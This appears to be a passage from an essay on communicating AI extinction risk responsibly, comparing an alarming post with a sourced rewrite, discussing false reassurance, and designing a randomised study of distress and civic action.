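> Some AI researchers think that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within ten years. In a survey published in September 2026, half of the AI researchers who answered gave a 10% chance or less that AI will ever wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. A quarter said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. These are opinions, and nobody can calculate the real figure. Researchers disagree about whether anyone is close to building an AI powerful enough to take control, and whether it would try. From January 2027, New York will require developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety plans. The national government tests new models only if the company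 agrees. If you want to help change that, you can call your representative once, through the Capitol switchboard on (202) 224-3121, and ask for compulsory safety tests. One call won't decide the matter, but the office will know that a voter cares. If you can't stop thinking about this or you are losing sleep, you can talk to a doctor or a therapist. In a crisis, you can call or text 988 at any hour.

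The evidence for these changes varies a lot:

| Change | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Says who made each estimate and how far they differ | Readers won't mistake one person's opinion for an established fact | None on distress; honesty is reason enough |
| Says what researchers dispute | Readers are less likely to conclude that doom is certain | None on distress; honesty again |
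| Leaves out the children | Extra fear doesn't seem to persuade anyone | Fair, but from 21 samples on other subjects |
| Says what governments are doing | Readers learn that laws can affect AI | Weak, since nobody knows whether these laws would prevent a takeover |
| Asks for one specific action | Readers have something to do besides worry | Good for health messages, weak for shared dangers |
| Says where to find help | A few readers will take the news badly | Untested, but it costs two sentences |

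The new version of the post could frighten some people more than the old one. A reader who dismissed the old version as hype might believe the new one because it cites its sources and makes clear what is still unknown. That wouldn't be a failure, since the aim is to avoid needless distress, and some unease is a natural response to a 10% chance of extinction.

Its bigger weakness is length. The new version is many times longer than the old one, and plenty of people won't finish it. A short post could keep the most important parts:

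> AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. A quarter say the chance is 1% or less, and another quarter say it is 25% or more. You can ask your representative for compulsory safety tests by calling (202) 224-3121.

This would probably still spread less widely than the alarming post, if people share gloomy messages about AI as readily as they share gloomy messages about the climate. A campaigner who wants attention above all may therefore prefer the alarming post. She would be causing more distress to reach more readers, and she can't be sure the extra readers will act.

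### Where comfort becomes false reassurance

A writer who wants to spare people distress will be tempted to make the situation sound slightly better than it is. For example, the writer could truthfully say that experts are working on the problem but leave out that, according to Hubinger, they don't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Readers might also relax on hearing that six technology companies have signed a safety accord if they aren't told that no court can enforce it.

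Exaggerating what readers can do is another kind of false reassurance. "Your call can stop this" would be untrue, though it would probably produce more calls than "one call won't decide the matter", because people respond to being told that an action works. People who call and see nothing change may then feel more helpless than before and trust the next campaign less.

Writers can check whether a comforting sentence would still be true if the pessimists turned out to be right, as "Lying awake won't make your children safer" would be. "Nobody will build anything like this in your lifetime" would be false if they were right, so a writer who isn't certain of it should leave it out or say whose opinion it is.

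Some sentences pass this check and still mislead. One example is "Most of the surveyed researchers think humanity will probably survive and keep its power." This is true, since three quarters of them put the chance that it won't at 25% or less. Dana is entitled to know this and may find it comforting. But she would never put her children on a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, so the sentence should accompany the numbers, not replace them.

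### How to test the two versions

Researchers could randomly assign people to read the alarming post, the long rewrite or an article about something unrelated. They would then need to measure three things separately:

- *Understanding.* Can people say who made the estimates, how widely they vary and what researchers disagree about? Asking people how likely a takeover is would not test this, because someone can understand the argument and reject it.
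- *Distress.* How do people's mood, sleep, worry and concentration change over the following three months?
- *Action.* How many people actually make the call? Researchers could give each group its own number that forwards to the switchboard, and count the calls.

By the earlier calculation, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise in serious distress from 10% to 12%. If the alarming post causes that rise and the rewrite causes only half of it, they would need about 16,000 people in each group to tell 12% from 11%. They could use fewer if they compared average scores on a distress questionnaire, where about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a *d* of 0.1. But, as in the Alzheimer's trials, an average could hide a few people who suffer badly.

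Excluding people with a history of anxiety would make the study safer but its result less useful. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone beforehand what the study is about, check on them the next day, and offer help to anyone who is struggling.

The rewrite differs from the alarming post in six ways, so if it did better, nobody would know which change was responsible. To find out, researchers could test all 64 combinations of including or leaving out each change. The study wouldn't need 64 times as many people, because everyone's answers would help measure the effect of every change. For example, half of all participants would see a phone number and half wouldn't, whatever else their version said, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing the two halves.

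The alarming post might also produce both more calls and more distress. Suppose 6% of people call after reading it and 12% are in serious distress, compared with 5% and 11% after the rewrite. For every 100,000 readers, the alarming post would produce 1,000 more calls and 1,000 more people in serious distress. Whether the calls are worth the distress depends on what a call achieves and how likely a takeover is, which the experiment can't measure. The researchers should say before they see the results how many extra calls would justify one more person in serious distress. Otherwise, campaigners and their critics can each pick the number that suits them afterwards.
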